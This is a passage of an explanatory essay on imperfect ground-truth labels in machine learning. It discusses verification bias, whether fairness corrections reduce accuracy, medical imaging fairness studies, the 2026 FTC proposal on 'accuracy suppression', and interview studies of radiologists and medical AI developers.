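These replies show that a reference made from facts can still be incomplete or answer the wrong question. They are good arguments for the weak reading but count against the strong one, because each depends on some answers being better than others. Verification bias is an error only if there is a right figure for the test's sensitivity, and the rule about asthma is dangerous only if asthma in fact raises the risk.

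Högberg and colleagues do not seem to hold the strong view either. They write that ignoring how people construct datasets makes it harder to find "different, possibly better, choices". If all references were equally good, coin tosses would serve a hospital as well as biopsies, and no choice could be better than another.

One practical way to compare references is to check a random sample of cases. The hospital with 40 untested patients could test a random tenth of the 940 whom its records list as healthy. It would expect to find about four who were ill, and could then estimate that the records miss about 40. This works only if the sample is random and large enough. In the prostate example, the corrected sensitivity of 60% depends on the four cancers among the unflagged men. If there had been two by chance, the estimate would have been 75%, and if there had been six, 50%. The simulation study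 on verification bias found the usual corrections inadequate when there are few such missed cases, as its full title states.

The hospital could also test only the 40 patients on whom the records and the better system disagree. All 40 would turn out to be ill, which would show that the system is right more often than the records. The FDA accepts this kind of check for that purpose if the test is itself a reference standard. But it warns against using the results to correct the records and then recalculating sensitivity and specificity, because the system and the records may agree on a patient and both be wrong.

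When no test can show whether the labels are correct, other evidence may help. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* cautions that ordinary data alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. It suggests comparing the labels with other health outcomes, examining some of the records more closely, or running a dedicated experiment. The study of medical costs used blood tests as this kind of evidence.

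Lenders can narrow the range of possible answers. D'Amour describes a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that uses a randomised trial in which humans make every decision, but only some of them get an AI system's advice. The two groups may approve different people, so the lender sees more outcomes. The resulting range is narrower than either group's records would give, but still not a single figure. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) takes another approach for neurological patients whose treatment prevented doctors from observing whether they would have recovered. It scores the model normally on patients with a known outcome, and separately against experts' guesses for the rest.

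Physicists have the most developed methods for working with imperfect references. The official second is the duration of 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a caesium atom that nothing disturbs. No such atom exists in a laboratory, so the world's best atomic clocks run at slightly different rates, and metrologists regard none of them as perfectly accurate. They study what disturbs each clock and estimate how far it departs from the definition. For example, they vary the density of the caesium atoms and work out how the clock would run if the density were zero. When they calibrate an ordinary clock against one of these atomic clocks, they include the atomic clock's estimated error in the result. Tal takes this as a model for machine learning and argues that developers should judge accuracy against a definition of what they want to know, and treat labels as imperfect evidence about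 it.

The comparison has limits, as Tal partly admits. Physicists have an excellent theory of caesium atoms, but nobody has a theory of hospital records that would show how far each label is from the truth. The method also needs a definition of the target. Tal notes that patients, doctors, insurers and managers may define it differently, and that they would have to settle this by discussion.

For example, better images or years of follow-up might show which of the doubtful knees will get worse, but they would not settle whether a knee with barely visible changes already counts as arthritic, because that depends partly on where people set the threshold. A clinic offering exercise classes could reasonably include these patients, and a surgeon selecting candidates for knee replacement could reasonably leave them out.

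## Whether correcting bias makes a system less accurate

A system's measured accuracy often falls when developers correct it for bias. This could mean that making the system fairer also makes it less accurate, or that the earlier figure was too high because the reference answers contained the same bias as the system.

### The case for a trade-off

In a hypothetical city, 200 people apply for apprenticeships, 100 from the north and 100 from the south. Assessors mark 60 of the northerners and 40 of the southerners as suitable. A program that copies the assessors exactly is 100% accurate by their records. The city then requires the program to accept the same share of each group, a rule called demographic parity. If the program accepts 60 from each, 20 of the southerners it accepts will be people the assessors marked as unsuitable, and its accuracy will fall to 90%. Accepting 40 or 50 from each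 also gives 90%, and no equal share gives a higher accuracy.

The general argument is short. Without the rule, developers can choose whichever version of a program scores highest, including any version that happens to satisfy the rule. With the rule, they have fewer versions to choose from. So on the same cases, with the same labels,

best score with the rule ≤ best score without it.

How much accuracy is lost depends on the rule. Requiring equal error rates would not reduce accuracy here, because the program that copies the assessors makes no errors in either group. With two groups of equal size, demographic parity lowers even a perfect program's accuracy by at least half the difference between the groups' rates, which is (0.6 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.1.

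If the assessors were right, this loss of accuracy means that twenty southerners start a course that doesn't suit them, or twenty suitable northerners miss out. Some differences between groups are real, and removing them from a system's outputs introduces errors. Breast cancer, for example, is far more common in women than in men, so a program that had to flag equal shares of both would miss ill women or frighten healthy men.

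### Scoring against the labels in dispute

The inequality assumes that both scores use the same labels, but not that the labels are right. If they are wrong, a fall in accuracy means that the system agrees less often with wrong answers, as happened with the hospital system that found 40 patients missing from the records.

Suppose that the assessors overlooked 20 suitable southerners, so that 60 people in each group are really suitable.

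| Program | Accuracy if the records are right | Accuracy if the assessors overlooked 20 southerners |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the records | 100% | 90% |
| Accepts 60 from each group and finds the 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Accepts 60 from each group, choosing the extra 20 southerners at random | 90% | 87% |

The last row shows that biased labels do not automatically justify a fairness rule. Only a third of the 60 rejected southerners are suitable, so a random choice accepts about seven suitable people and about 13 unsuitable ones, which is less accurate than copying the biased records. The rule improves real accuracy only if more than half of the extra people it lets in are suitable. This is likely if the overlooked southerners had grades like those of the people the assessors accepted, because the program would then rank them above the other rejected southerners.

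Wick, Panda and Tristan tested the idea in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019). Real data comes with no correct set of labels for comparison, so they started with data they treated as fair and added increasing amounts of two kinds of bias, according to *How to be fair?* (2024). Label bias gives some people the wrong label. Selection bias leaves the labels unchanged but puts the wrong mix of people into the data, as would happen if the southerners who applied were mostly the weaker ones. The researchers then scored the models on both the biased and the fair data.

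The fairer models looked less accurate when tested against biased labels, but a model could be both fairer and more accurate when tested against fair ones. Wick, Panda and Tristan concluded that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is a false notion. Their own results limit this conclusion, since they acknowledge that every fairness-aware model did badly under selection bias except one, which also learned from data about people without labels. *How to be fair?* adds that reweighing, which gives some training examples more influence than others, corrects selection bias but not label bias. The experiment also started from groups that were nearly alike, so it shows what happens if two real groups are alike underneath, but developers still have to find out whether they are.

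### When a fairness rule helps and when it backfires

Liao and Naghizadeh analysed mathematically how errors in training data affect several fairness rules. In their model, a firm accepts everyone whose score is above a threshold and can set a different threshold for each of two groups. Past decision-makers recognised only a share *β* of the qualified people in the disadvantaged group and labelled the rest unqualified. The firm sets its thresholds using these labels, and Liao and Naghizadeh check the results against the true labels.

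They found that, despite this error, a rule that equalises acceptance rates or sensitivity (here, the share of qualified people the firm accepts) still holds for the true labels, but a rule that equalises the false alarm rate does not.

In the apprenticeship example, suppose a program accepts 48 of the 60 suitable southerners (80%) and 10 of the 40 unsuitable ones (25%). If the assessors mislabel 20 suitable people at random, the program will accept about 32 of the 40 still labelled suitable, which is again 80%. But it will also accept about 16 of the 20 mislabelled people, so its false alarm rate will appear to be 26 / 60 = 43%. A developer who lowered that rate to match the northerners' would reject suitable southerners.

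Liao and Naghizadeh also tested the fairness rules on American credit scores. They treated the repayment rates in the data as correct, then lowered them for Black borrowers to simulate biased labels. Without a fairness rule, the lender would have excluded all Black borrowers, even when the bias was fairly small. Every fairness rule prevented this. But equalising acceptance rates or sensitivity raised the threshold for White borrowers too, so the lender turned away good customers in both groups and earned less than it would have with correct data.

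Liao and Naghizadeh changed some of the training labels in two other datasets, one about income and one about credit in Germany. Models with a fairness rule were sometimes more accurate than the model without one. The researchers explain that the rule stopped the models from fitting the false labels too closely.

The results change if the error is in the inputs instead of the labels. When Liao and Naghizadeh made the scores of qualified people in the disadvantaged group too low, equalising acceptance rates or sensitivity no longer achieved its aim, while equalising false alarms still did. The right rule therefore depends on which part of the data is wrong, and the wrong rule can both reduce the firm's earnings and increase unfairness.

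### Two assumptions about unequal records

Most people who argue about the trade-off disagree about what unequal records mean. *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) sets out two possible assumptions. It distinguishes what decision-makers want to know, such as ability, from what they can observe, such as grades.

One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that observations show people roughly as they are. A fair program then treats people with similar records similarly, and the difference between 60 and 40 reflects a real difference between the groups. The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups are alike in what matters and their records differ because measurement or opportunity was unequal. Under this assumption, treating similar records similarly preserves an error, and equal acceptance rates bring the program's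 decisions closer to the truth.

Friedler and colleagues show that a method designed to be fair under one assumption can be unfair under the other. The records alone cannot determine which assumption to choose, because the figures of 60 and 40 are compatible with both.

The truth may also lie between the two. If 50 southerners are really suitable, a program that copies the records rejects ten suitable people, and one that accepts 60 from each group accepts ten unsuitable people. Both are 95% accurate. In this example, equal acceptance improves accuracy only if more than half of the recorded gap is false.

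Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell apply a similar distinction to European law in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021). They call a fairness measure "bias preserving" if a program that reproduces its labels perfectly always passes it. Equal error rates are an example. The program that copies the apprenticeship records makes no errors in either group when judged against those records, so it passes regardless of what caused the difference between 60 and 40. Demographic parity is "bias transforming" because the same program fails it and someone has to explain the gap.

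"Bias Preservation in Machine Learning" argues that EU non-discrimination law aims to reduce existing inequality as well as prevent new discrimination. A developer who chooses a bias-preserving measure for decisions about people may therefore have to justify the inequality it leaves in place. This seems right for hiring, where the labels are often past decisions by people who may have been prejudiced. It is less persuasive for a cancer test with reliable biopsies, because the test is supposed to reproduce the recorded difference between groups.

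### Evidence that could decide between them

Accepting some rejected applicants at random would give the most direct evidence on the apprenticeships. If the assessors had overlooked 20 southerners and the city accepted 15 rejected people from each group, about five of the 15 southerners would do well and none of the northerners would. If the records were right, none of the 30 would do well. Real results would be less clear-cut, and the trial would have to be large enough to distinguish a difference from chance.

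An easier check is to compare people who only just got in. If 90% of the borderline southerners finish the course, compared with 75% of the borderline northerners, the assessors were probably demanding more of southerners. Comparing everyone who got in is less reliable, because a few outstanding southerners could raise their group's average even if the assessors applied the same standard to both groups.

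Sometimes a better measurement is available. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help improve racial disparities in healthcare?* describes kidney function estimates that are adjusted for race. The adjustment raises the estimate for Black patients, which can delay their diagnosis and treatment. Its defenders have to assume that the difference between races is real, which researchers can test by directly measuring how fast the kidneys filter blood in patients of both races.

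If southern schools are worse, though, southerners may really be less well prepared, and the records may correctly predict who will struggle. Some people would still say that the city should not hold bad schools against applicants. Equal acceptance would then make the predictions less accurate, and the city would have to decide whether it was worth the lost accuracy, which evidence alone can't settle. The city might also pay for a preparatory course.

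### Recent medical results

In medicine, researchers can often check a diagnosis against a biopsy, so they can measure a fairness method's effect on accuracy more reliably than employers can. The results are mixed. According to THIS Institute's *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, fairness methods in practice often make a model worse for the groups it served well rather than better for the others. If a model finds 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another, missing more cancers in the first group would narrow the gap without helping anyone. The institute proposes asking how many people in each group a model helps, harms or misses.

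A recent training method seems to avoid this problem. Zhang, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification*, describe the method, and Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (2026) reports its publication in *npj Digital Medicine*. The method works on models that link images to text. For each training image, the program calculates how strongly the model prefers the correct diagnosis to the best alternative. It then adds a penalty if this margin is distributed differently among groups defined by age, sex and sometimes race:

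total penalty = ordinary penalty + 0.5 × difference between the groups' margins.

Developers need the patients' demographic details during training, but doctors who use the finished model don't have to enter them.

Zhang and colleagues compared the method with ordinary training and with several older fairness methods. They used HAM10000, the collection of skin images used to train one of the algorithms in the Stanford test. The gap in the table is the largest difference in sensitivity between any two of six groups.

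| Training method | AUC | Largest gap in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 50 points |
| Concentrating on the worst-served group | 0.92 | 46 points |
| Balancing accuracy across groups | 0.92 | 31 points |
| Giving some examples more weight | 0.97 | 28 points |
| New method | 0.97 | 26 points |

Two of the older methods lowered the AUC, as expected if correcting bias reduces accuracy. The new method raised it, and giving some examples more weight raised it almost as much. On 1,990 test images, the new method missed 46 of 379 cancers, compared with 64 for ordinary training. This is consistent with the inequality because ordinary training rarely finds the best possible model for new patients, so an extra penalty can lead to a better one.

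Ordinary training may create some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues took eight existing models, four of them already adapted to medicine, and trained them further on skin images in the usual way. Overall AUC rose for all eight, but the gap in sensitivity widened for seven.

The other results are weaker. On photographs of the eye, the AUC for glaucoma rose only from 0.71 to 0.72, which could be chance, and the reported gap fell from 41 points to 31. The new model missed 521 of 721 cases, compared with 549 before. On a separate collection of skin images, the gap was 15 points, compared with 23 for ordinary training, but the AUC was 0.76 compared with 0.77. So the gain in accuracy disappeared on outside data, although there was no clear loss.

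The size of the reduction is also uncertain, because the paper's counts of missed cases in each group don't match its reported gaps. For skin cancer, the counts give a gap of 28 points with ordinary training and 20 with the new method. For glaucoma, they give 30 and 32, which would mean the gap grew slightly. The counts might come from a different training run. Some groups were also very small. Only eight men aged 40 or under had skin cancer, so one missed case changes the measured sensitivity for that group by 12.5 points.

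*FairMed-VLM* reports a larger gain in accuracy on six sets of medical images, from 73.1% to 78.3%, while the gap in demographic parity fell from 14.2% to 6.2%. The accuracy result is encouraging, but demographic parity is a questionable target in diagnosis because some diseases are more common in some groups.

These improvements may not carry over to new settings. Lab Manager's *AI Medical Image Analyses Can Be Biased* describes MIT research in which retraining made imaging models fairer for patients like those in the training data. When the researchers applied the models to patients from other hospitals, the gaps reappeared.

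All of these methods assume the labels are correct. According to UCLA Health, a UCLA model for finding undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease instead learns from confirmed cases and from patients whose status is unknown, so its developers don't have to count everyone without a diagnosis as healthy. This matters because doctors miss the disease more often in some racial and ethnic groups than in others.

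### The US dispute over "truthful" outputs

In the United States, the argument about accuracy has become a dispute between the federal government and the states. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which claimed that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the order told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to address how state laws that require changes to accurate outputs can conflict with federal law. The FTC had 90 days to do this, according to Moriarty's *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026), but it published a proposal almost four months late, on 1 July 2026.

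The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC argues that customers expect an AI system to give the best answer it can, so a company may deceive them if it secretly steers the system towards another aim, such as equity or the correction of historical injustices. In its summary of the proposal, the FTC applies this even to a company trying to comply with a state law, and names Colorado's. A company might avoid the problem by clearly telling customers about any aims they would not expect.

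Twenty-one attorneys general, led by the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), asked the FTC not to adopt the statement. They argue that no output is neutral, because developers always shape a model through their choice of data and later training. They also think customers expect products to comply with the law. One of their examples is a company that settled a federal case over software that automatically rejected job applicants above a certain age.

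Other critics object to the FTC's idea of accuracy. The law firm ZwillGen, in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), says the proposal misunderstands both how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means. The National Consumer Law Center, in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, accuses the FTC of treating any attempt to address bias as a loss of accuracy. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government should not make itself the arbiter of truth.

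The FTC has a reasonable point about questions with a factual answer. If a developer trains a chatbot to name the wrong winner of an election, the answer is false, whatever the developer intended. But the accuracy of a score for a patient or a job applicant depends on how well its label measures what the user wants to know. The hospitals that bought the cost-based care tool wanted to know who was ill. By the FTC's own test of what customers expect, replacing the cost label with a health label would have made the tool more accurate for its purpose, even though it would have predicted cost slightly less well.

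The attorneys general also overstate their case when they write that none of the changes companies make to comply with the law reduces accuracy. That is often true, but a law that forbids a useful input, or requires equal results where groups really differ, can make predictions worse. A legislature may reasonably accept this loss of accuracy, and its decision is easier to defend if it acknowledges the loss.

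The proposal could also discourage companies from looking for bias. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) notes that the proposal separates ordinary errors from deliberate steering. A company that left a skew from its training data uncorrected might therefore face less legal risk than one that tried to correct it.

The proposal's legal force is also uncertain. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* quotes the FTC's argument that federal law overrides a state law that would require a company to deceive its customers. The Massachusetts Attorney General and her colleagues reply that only Congress or the courts can override state law, and that the FTC Act does not expressly do so. Colorado repealed its original act and passed an amended version on 14 May 2026, and the FTC's proposal covers the amended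 version too. Public comments closed on 31 July, and at the end of August the official record of the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still listed it as a proposal.

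## How healthcare and technology experts describe the problem

In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) describe how managers in the radiology department of a major American hospital decided whether to believe the accuracy figures of AI tools the hospital might adopt. The researchers watched them for 11 months in 2019, sitting in on 31 meetings and carrying out 22 interviews. Most of the managers also read scans every day or week, so they could compare the tools with their own work.

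### Five tools with high scores

The department picked five tools to try, largely because of the scores their developers reported. It then tested each in a pilot study, and its own radiologists supplied most of the reference answers.

| Tool's task | Developers' reported score | Developers' reference answers | Hospital's reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline brain tumours on MRI scans | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three regions | Outlines by one of four experts, with a neuroradiologist's corrections | Outlines by one senior neuroradiologist |
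| Estimate bone age from a child's hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
| Find cancer on mammograms | 0.93, which was 0.11 above radiologists | Biopsies within 120 days | One breast radiologist's diagnoses |
| Classify breast lumps on ultrasound | 0.88, about 0.05 above experts | Biopsies, or a doctor's diagnosis after a year | Biopsies or a three-month follow-up for some cases, one radiologist's opinion for most |
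| Sort chest X-rays by urgency | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for another | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists |

Most of these scores are AUCs. The brain tumour scores measure overlap instead:

overlap score = 2 × shared area / (tool's area + expert's area).

If the tool and the expert each mark 1,000 pixels and have 840 of them in common, the score is 0.84.

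None of the tools met expectations in the pilots. When the managers saw the brain tumour tool's outlines on a screen, one, whom the paper calls Vivian, said, "The segmentation is atrocious! It takes half the scalp with it." Lebovitz and colleagues describe the pilot results without giving scores, so the size of the drop is unknown.

It is also unclear how much of the disappointment was due to errors by the tools. The developers of the mammogram tool had checked it against biopsies, whereas the hospital checked it against one radiologist's opinion. If the tool correctly found a cancer that this radiologist had missed, the hospital's check would count that as an error. The managers came to suspect that this was happening. Stella, who worked on that pilot, said that the model was often wrong but that there were also "a lot of situations where the radiologist was wrong".

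### Recorded answers and working practice

The managers explained the results by comparing how the tools reached their answers with how they themselves did. Radiologists normally compare a mammogram with the patient's earlier ones, and the profession regards skipping that step as malpractice. But the radiologists who read mammograms for the tool's developers saw only the current image, so that people and software would have the same information. One manager called this "not even close to real practice". The ultrasound tool worked from two cropped images and ignored clinical details that the managers considered very important.

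Lebovitz and colleagues call the answer recorded in a label "know-what" and the working practice behind it "know-how". Know-how includes recognising when to order another scan or ask a colleague, which the label does not record. The profession also judges radiologists partly by their know-how. A radiologist sued over a wrong diagnosis can defend herself by showing that she followed proper practice, but a tool is evaluated only on whether its answer matches the label.

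At first the managers asked who had made the developers' labels, and were reassured if experienced specialists had. After the pilots they began to doubt their own labels too. Looking at their neuroradiologist's outline of a tumour on the screen, they noticed patchy areas in it and described very different ways they would have drawn it. The outline was acceptable under the department's usual protocol, but Vivian wondered whether the protocol "just isn't a good standard, in general". Nadia, who was assessing the bone age tool, asked, "is using our opinions a good way to train and test the machine?"

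The study makes a strong case that labels leave out much of what experts do. It does not show that the experts' fuller method is right more often, because the researchers did not check the labels or the experts' method against patients' later outcomes. They cite estimates that diagnostic errors affect 10% to 20% of cases in ordinary practice. A hospital could test the value of know-how more directly by having radiologists read the same mammograms twice, once without the patients' earlier images and once with them, and comparing both sets of answers with biopsies and later cancers.

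### Why three tools still went forward

The managers could not tell whether the benefits of the two breast tools would justify the risk of new errors. The ultrasound tool also seemed likely to slow radiologists down, because they had to draw two boxes around each lump. The other three tools moved closer to being used.

The managers saw the lack of a good standard for brain tumours and bone age as a reason to use the tools. They hoped that using them would help improve the methods, and Vivian thought the existing way of measuring tumours was so bad that "almost anything would be an improvement". This is a good reason to look for a new method, but it is hard to reconcile with a tumour outline that included half the scalp. The managers also hoped to save time, but the pilots had not measured this.

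The case for the chest X-ray tool was better. Radiologists would still read every image, so the tool would change only the order in which they read them. A manager called Leslie in the paper was "okay with the model being wrong sometimes", as long as its mistakes were false alarms rather than missed urgent cases.

False alarms matter here too, because a tool that raises many of them gives less help to the patients it catches and does more harm to those it misses. In a hypothetical queue of 40 X-rays, suppose an urgent one is 20th and the tool flags six others, three ahead of it and three behind. The urgent X-ray moves up to fourth if the tool flags it and drops to 23rd if the tool misses it, which is only slightly worse than having no tool. If the tool instead flags 20 others, ten ahead and ten behind, the urgent X-ray is 11th when flagged and 30th when missed.

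The decision rested only partly on evidence. The department head had already approved the tool, and one manager said that as long as it was efficient, "there's no questioning it".

### Three views of bias among 72 experts

The managers worried about whether the tools were accurate at all, and the paper contains little about whether the tools made more errors for some patients than for others. In *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence*, Aquino, Carter and colleagues (2023) asked 72 people who develop, sell, regulate or use healthcare AI about that second problem. They interviewed 22 clinicians, 17 regulatory experts and ten developers, and the rest were researchers, entrepreneurs, managers of screening programmes and patient representatives.

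Most participants thought that bias was a real problem, a view Aquino and colleagues call "bias-critical". A small group accepted that AI was biased but thought its benefits outweighed the harm, or that it was no worse than what patients already had ("bias-apologist"). Another small group denied that there was a problem ("bias-denial"). The labels favor the critical view, which the researchers say they share.

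The researchers do not report how many people held each view. A count would have meant little, because they chose participants for variety and stopped when further interviews added few new ideas. Interviews like these are good evidence of how people reason, and can uncover a line of reasoning that a larger survey would miss. They cannot show how common bias is in AI systems, because that requires testing the systems.

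The critics were mainly clinicians and regulatory experts. Several disputed the idea that computers are objective. A patients' representative said that an AI system, like a human brain, "can only work with what's been put into it". A researcher pointed to the assumptions developers make when choosing a program's settings.

Experts who thought the benefits outweighed the harm often compared AI with doctors. An entrepreneur called the concern about AI valid but said, "We're used to hurting people the old way, with biased old doctors." A screening manager argued that algorithms have biases as people do, "but those biases are able to be measured".

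The comparison with doctors is fair. A hospital should ask whether its patients would do better with a tool than without it, and a somewhat biased tool could pass that test. But the ability to measure bias helps only if someone uses it. In Tradeoffs' *Lots of Hospitals Using AI, Few Testing for Bias* (2025), the health policy researcher Paige Nong describes new findings on American hospitals as "like a blinking red light". AJMC's *Unveiling the AI Equity Gap* (2024) discusses an earlier study of hers, which found that academic medical centres gave minimal consideration to equity when setting rules for AI.

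The people who denied the problem included developers, entrepreneurs and screening managers, but no regulatory or legal experts. Some thought bias was more of a problem elsewhere, including an entrepreneur who said of Australia, "I think it's more of a concern in health systems like the US." Others thought medical images could not be biased, including a developer who said, "An image is just an image that you create from a machine".

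### Testing "a rib fracture is a rib fracture"

One clinician said that two people's brain scans look alike whatever their race or nationality, that "a rib fracture is a rib fracture", and that the same is true of a broken vertebra or a collapsed lung, so "there is no bias there".

An AI tool can be biased in detecting broken ribs even though, as the clinician says, a rib is either broken or not, whatever the colour of the patient's skin. The tool works from an image taken by a particular machine, and it has learned from labels that particular doctors wrote about the patients who got a scan. For the tool to be unbiased, the images, the labels and the selection of patients for scanning would all have to be equally good for everyone.

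Aquino and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that, even before AI was involved, doctors used scans less often and less appropriately for racial and gender minorities. They also cite evidence that minority patients in the United States are more likely to go to hospitals with poorer imaging equipment, where the doctors reading the scans may not be imaging specialists.

In a hypothetical example, suppose a tool finds 95% of rib fractures on images from good machines and 75% on images from old ones. If 10% of one group's images come from old machines, the tool finds 93% of that group's fractures. If 40% of another group's images come from old machines, it finds 87%. The tool misses nearly twice the share of fractures in the second group, even though the fractures are the same in both.

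If the doctors at the poorer hospitals also miss more fractures, more of their labels will be wrong, and testing against those same labels won't reveal the errors.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that models reading chest X-rays missed disease more often in some groups than in others. This is the most direct evidence against the clinician's claim, which does not hold for medical imaging in general. They did not examine rib fractures separately, so the claim might still hold for an obvious break on a clear scan.

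The entrepreneur's claim that nobody had seen evidence of bias in Australia is harder to settle. Aquino and colleagues cite unequal access to imaging in Australia and the UK, which gives AI developers there skewed training data. This makes bias likely but does not show that any Australian tool is biased. The absence of evidence does not rule out bias either, since people seldom find such evidence without looking for it.

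The researchers suggest that the interviewees who denied the problem had unknowingly absorbed prejudices from society, but the interviews do not show this. It seems at least as likely that the clinician was thinking about anatomy, a familiar subject, rather than about where training labels come from.

### Who should act on bias

Even the participants who wanted something done disagreed about who should do it. One developer said the answer was more data of the right kind, but that getting it was "outside science and technology really". Another, who admitted to using biased datasets, said "we're using the data we can get". An entrepreneur argued instead that since everyone knows about racism, sexism and ageism, everyone should expect to test for them.

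Aquino and colleagues agree with the entrepreneur and draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker. She argues that people can be responsible for what they should have known and what they ought to be able to control, even if they are not to blame for it. A developer who did not cause unequal healthcare could still have a duty to stop a product from repeating it.

The argument is most convincing for things the developer can control. A small company can count the Indigenous patients in its data and tell customers the number, even though it can't make hospitals scan more of them. A clinician in the study wanted publications to include this kind of information. For example, a paper would state that an algorithm reads chest X-rays well "in Caucasian males over the age of 70", if those were the patients in the test, rather than just that it reads them well.

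Another clinician wanted doctors to work with developers from the start, because doctors know the peculiarities of their own patients. A regulatory expert pointed out that a biased system could also break the law, and proposed technical standards for fairness, with legal protection for companies that met them. The standards would give companies a clear target, but they would be only as good as the reference answers behind them. For example, the tool that predicted medical costs would have passed a test that compared its predictions with actual costs.

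### Whether to record race

The experts also disagreed about whether data for AI should include race, sexuality, income and similar details. A small number, mostly researchers and developers, wanted to leave them out. One developer feared that a system would be biased for or against an ethnic group if the data showed who belonged to it, and said that ethnic categories are "human classifications, they are not scientific classifications".

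Clinicians, entrepreneurs, regulatory experts and patients' representatives were more often in favour of recording patients' personal and social details. One clinician said that a model could be inaccurate without information on employment, housing and alcohol use, which medical records often lack. A patients' representative had noticed that questionnaires often leave asexuality off the list of sexualities, so nobody can choose it and it is missing from the data. A regulatory expert wanted to compare health records with the census to find people who never see a doctor. A hospital can't find these people in its own records, even if it carefully measures accuracy for each group.

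Many developers and regulatory experts were undecided. Computers need separate categories, but people often do not fit into just one. One regulatory expert said of their ethnic backgrounds, "I've got 10, so what do you use?" Another expert accepted that adding more dark-skinned faces to the training data could make face recognition fairer in one sense, but objected that the police might then use it more aggressively against dark-skinned people.

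Part of this dispute comes from confusing whether a tool should use race as an input with whether developers should record race to compare error rates afterwards. Developers can do the second without the first. The developer's fear applies only to using race as an input, and removing it may achieve little if the system can infer race from other details. The worries about crude categories and surveillance apply to both uses. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) gives hospital leaders criteria for deciding case by case whether a model should keep race or ancestry as a variable.

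### How developers rate their own systems

In *Artificial Intelligence Bias in Health Care*, Vorisek, Stellmach and colleagues (2023) analysed the answers that 151 developers of medical AI gave to a survey in late 2021. The results are a rough measure of opinion among these respondents only. They were volunteers with a median age of 30, and 92% of them worked in Germany. Another 183 people started the survey but did not finish it.

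In a survey by Vorisek and colleagues, 13% of respondents rated their own system as very fair, 31% as fair, 34% as moderately fair, and 13% as barely fair or not fair at all. The researchers asked everyone who had not chosen "very fair" what prevented their system from being fairer. Of this group, 68% cited a lack of fair data, 49% a lack of guidelines, 45% a lack of knowledge, and 9% a lack of support from their superiors or institution.

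These ratings are opinions, and some of the developers may have had little evidence for them, since a developer can't know whether a system is fair without testing it on different groups. Half used data from a single centre, and only 52% said their project had reached practical testing. One in six did not know any of the listed methods for preventing bias, such as statistical analysis or collecting details of patients' backgrounds.

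Developers in clinical settings were the most critical. Three of 12 rated their system as barely fair or worse, compared with ten of 104 in science and one of 22 in industry. Perhaps people who work near patients see more failures, but the clinical group was so small that one different answer would have changed its figure by eight percentage points.

### Working with muddy ground truth

The survey shows that developers worry about their data, but it doesn't show how they decide that the data are good enough. In *This ground truth is muddy anyway*, Högberg (2025) put that question to 15 researchers and doctoral students who develop medical AI in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands. She gives them pseudonyms.

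Johan trains algorithms to find abnormalities in ultrasound images, using labels from a medical register. If the register mentions no abnormality, the patient may have had none, or someone may have found one and not recorded it. Johan has to assume one or the other to continue, and "to say, this is my ground truth". Christian gets better labels by having neurologists paint the regions of the brain by hand on each slice of a scan, which can take a whole day for one brain.

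The article's title comes from Aksel's explanation of why he would be happy to use synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real records. Aksel looks for risk factors in health records. He knows some diagnoses are wrong, and says doctors use perhaps a hundred of the thousands of available codes. The ground truth was muddy anyway, he said, so "there might be some flaws but we don't really care", as long as the data were realistic on a larger scale. Högberg reads this as pragmatism, not contempt for accuracy.

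Aksel's reasoning holds for random errors, but not for errors that consistently go in one direction for a particular group, because synthetic records will repeat those errors. Johan made a related point about synthetic data: "you're not getting anything that you don't already have".

Lars, who develops algorithms for signals such as heartbeats, said that a machine can't be better than the doctor if the doctor's answers are the ground truth. He is right about mistakes that most doctors share, but a model can avoid random ones. Suppose doctors label a certain kind of image correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes at random. A model that always gives the most common label will be right every time, but it will match only 80% of the doctors' labels, so a test against those labels would not show that it is better than the doctors.

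To get better labels, Niclas, who predicts breast cancer, counts a woman as having cancer if she develops it within five years of the scan, so that the model can learn from signs that radiologists missed. Some of those cancers may not have existed at the time of the scan. He also prefers data from university hospitals, because he has read that one hospital's judgements can be up to four times as accurate as another's. This probably improves the labels but could make the patients less typical. Hanna, who works on finding tumours, had a related problem because all her images came from one hospital with one make of scanner.

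People who label data also shape the questions as they work. In *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels* (2021), Muller and colleagues studied teams in which subject experts labelled the data. Some teams followed a plan made in advance, some revised their categories as they went, and others improvised. Revising a category can improve it, but the same label may then mean different things in early and late cases.

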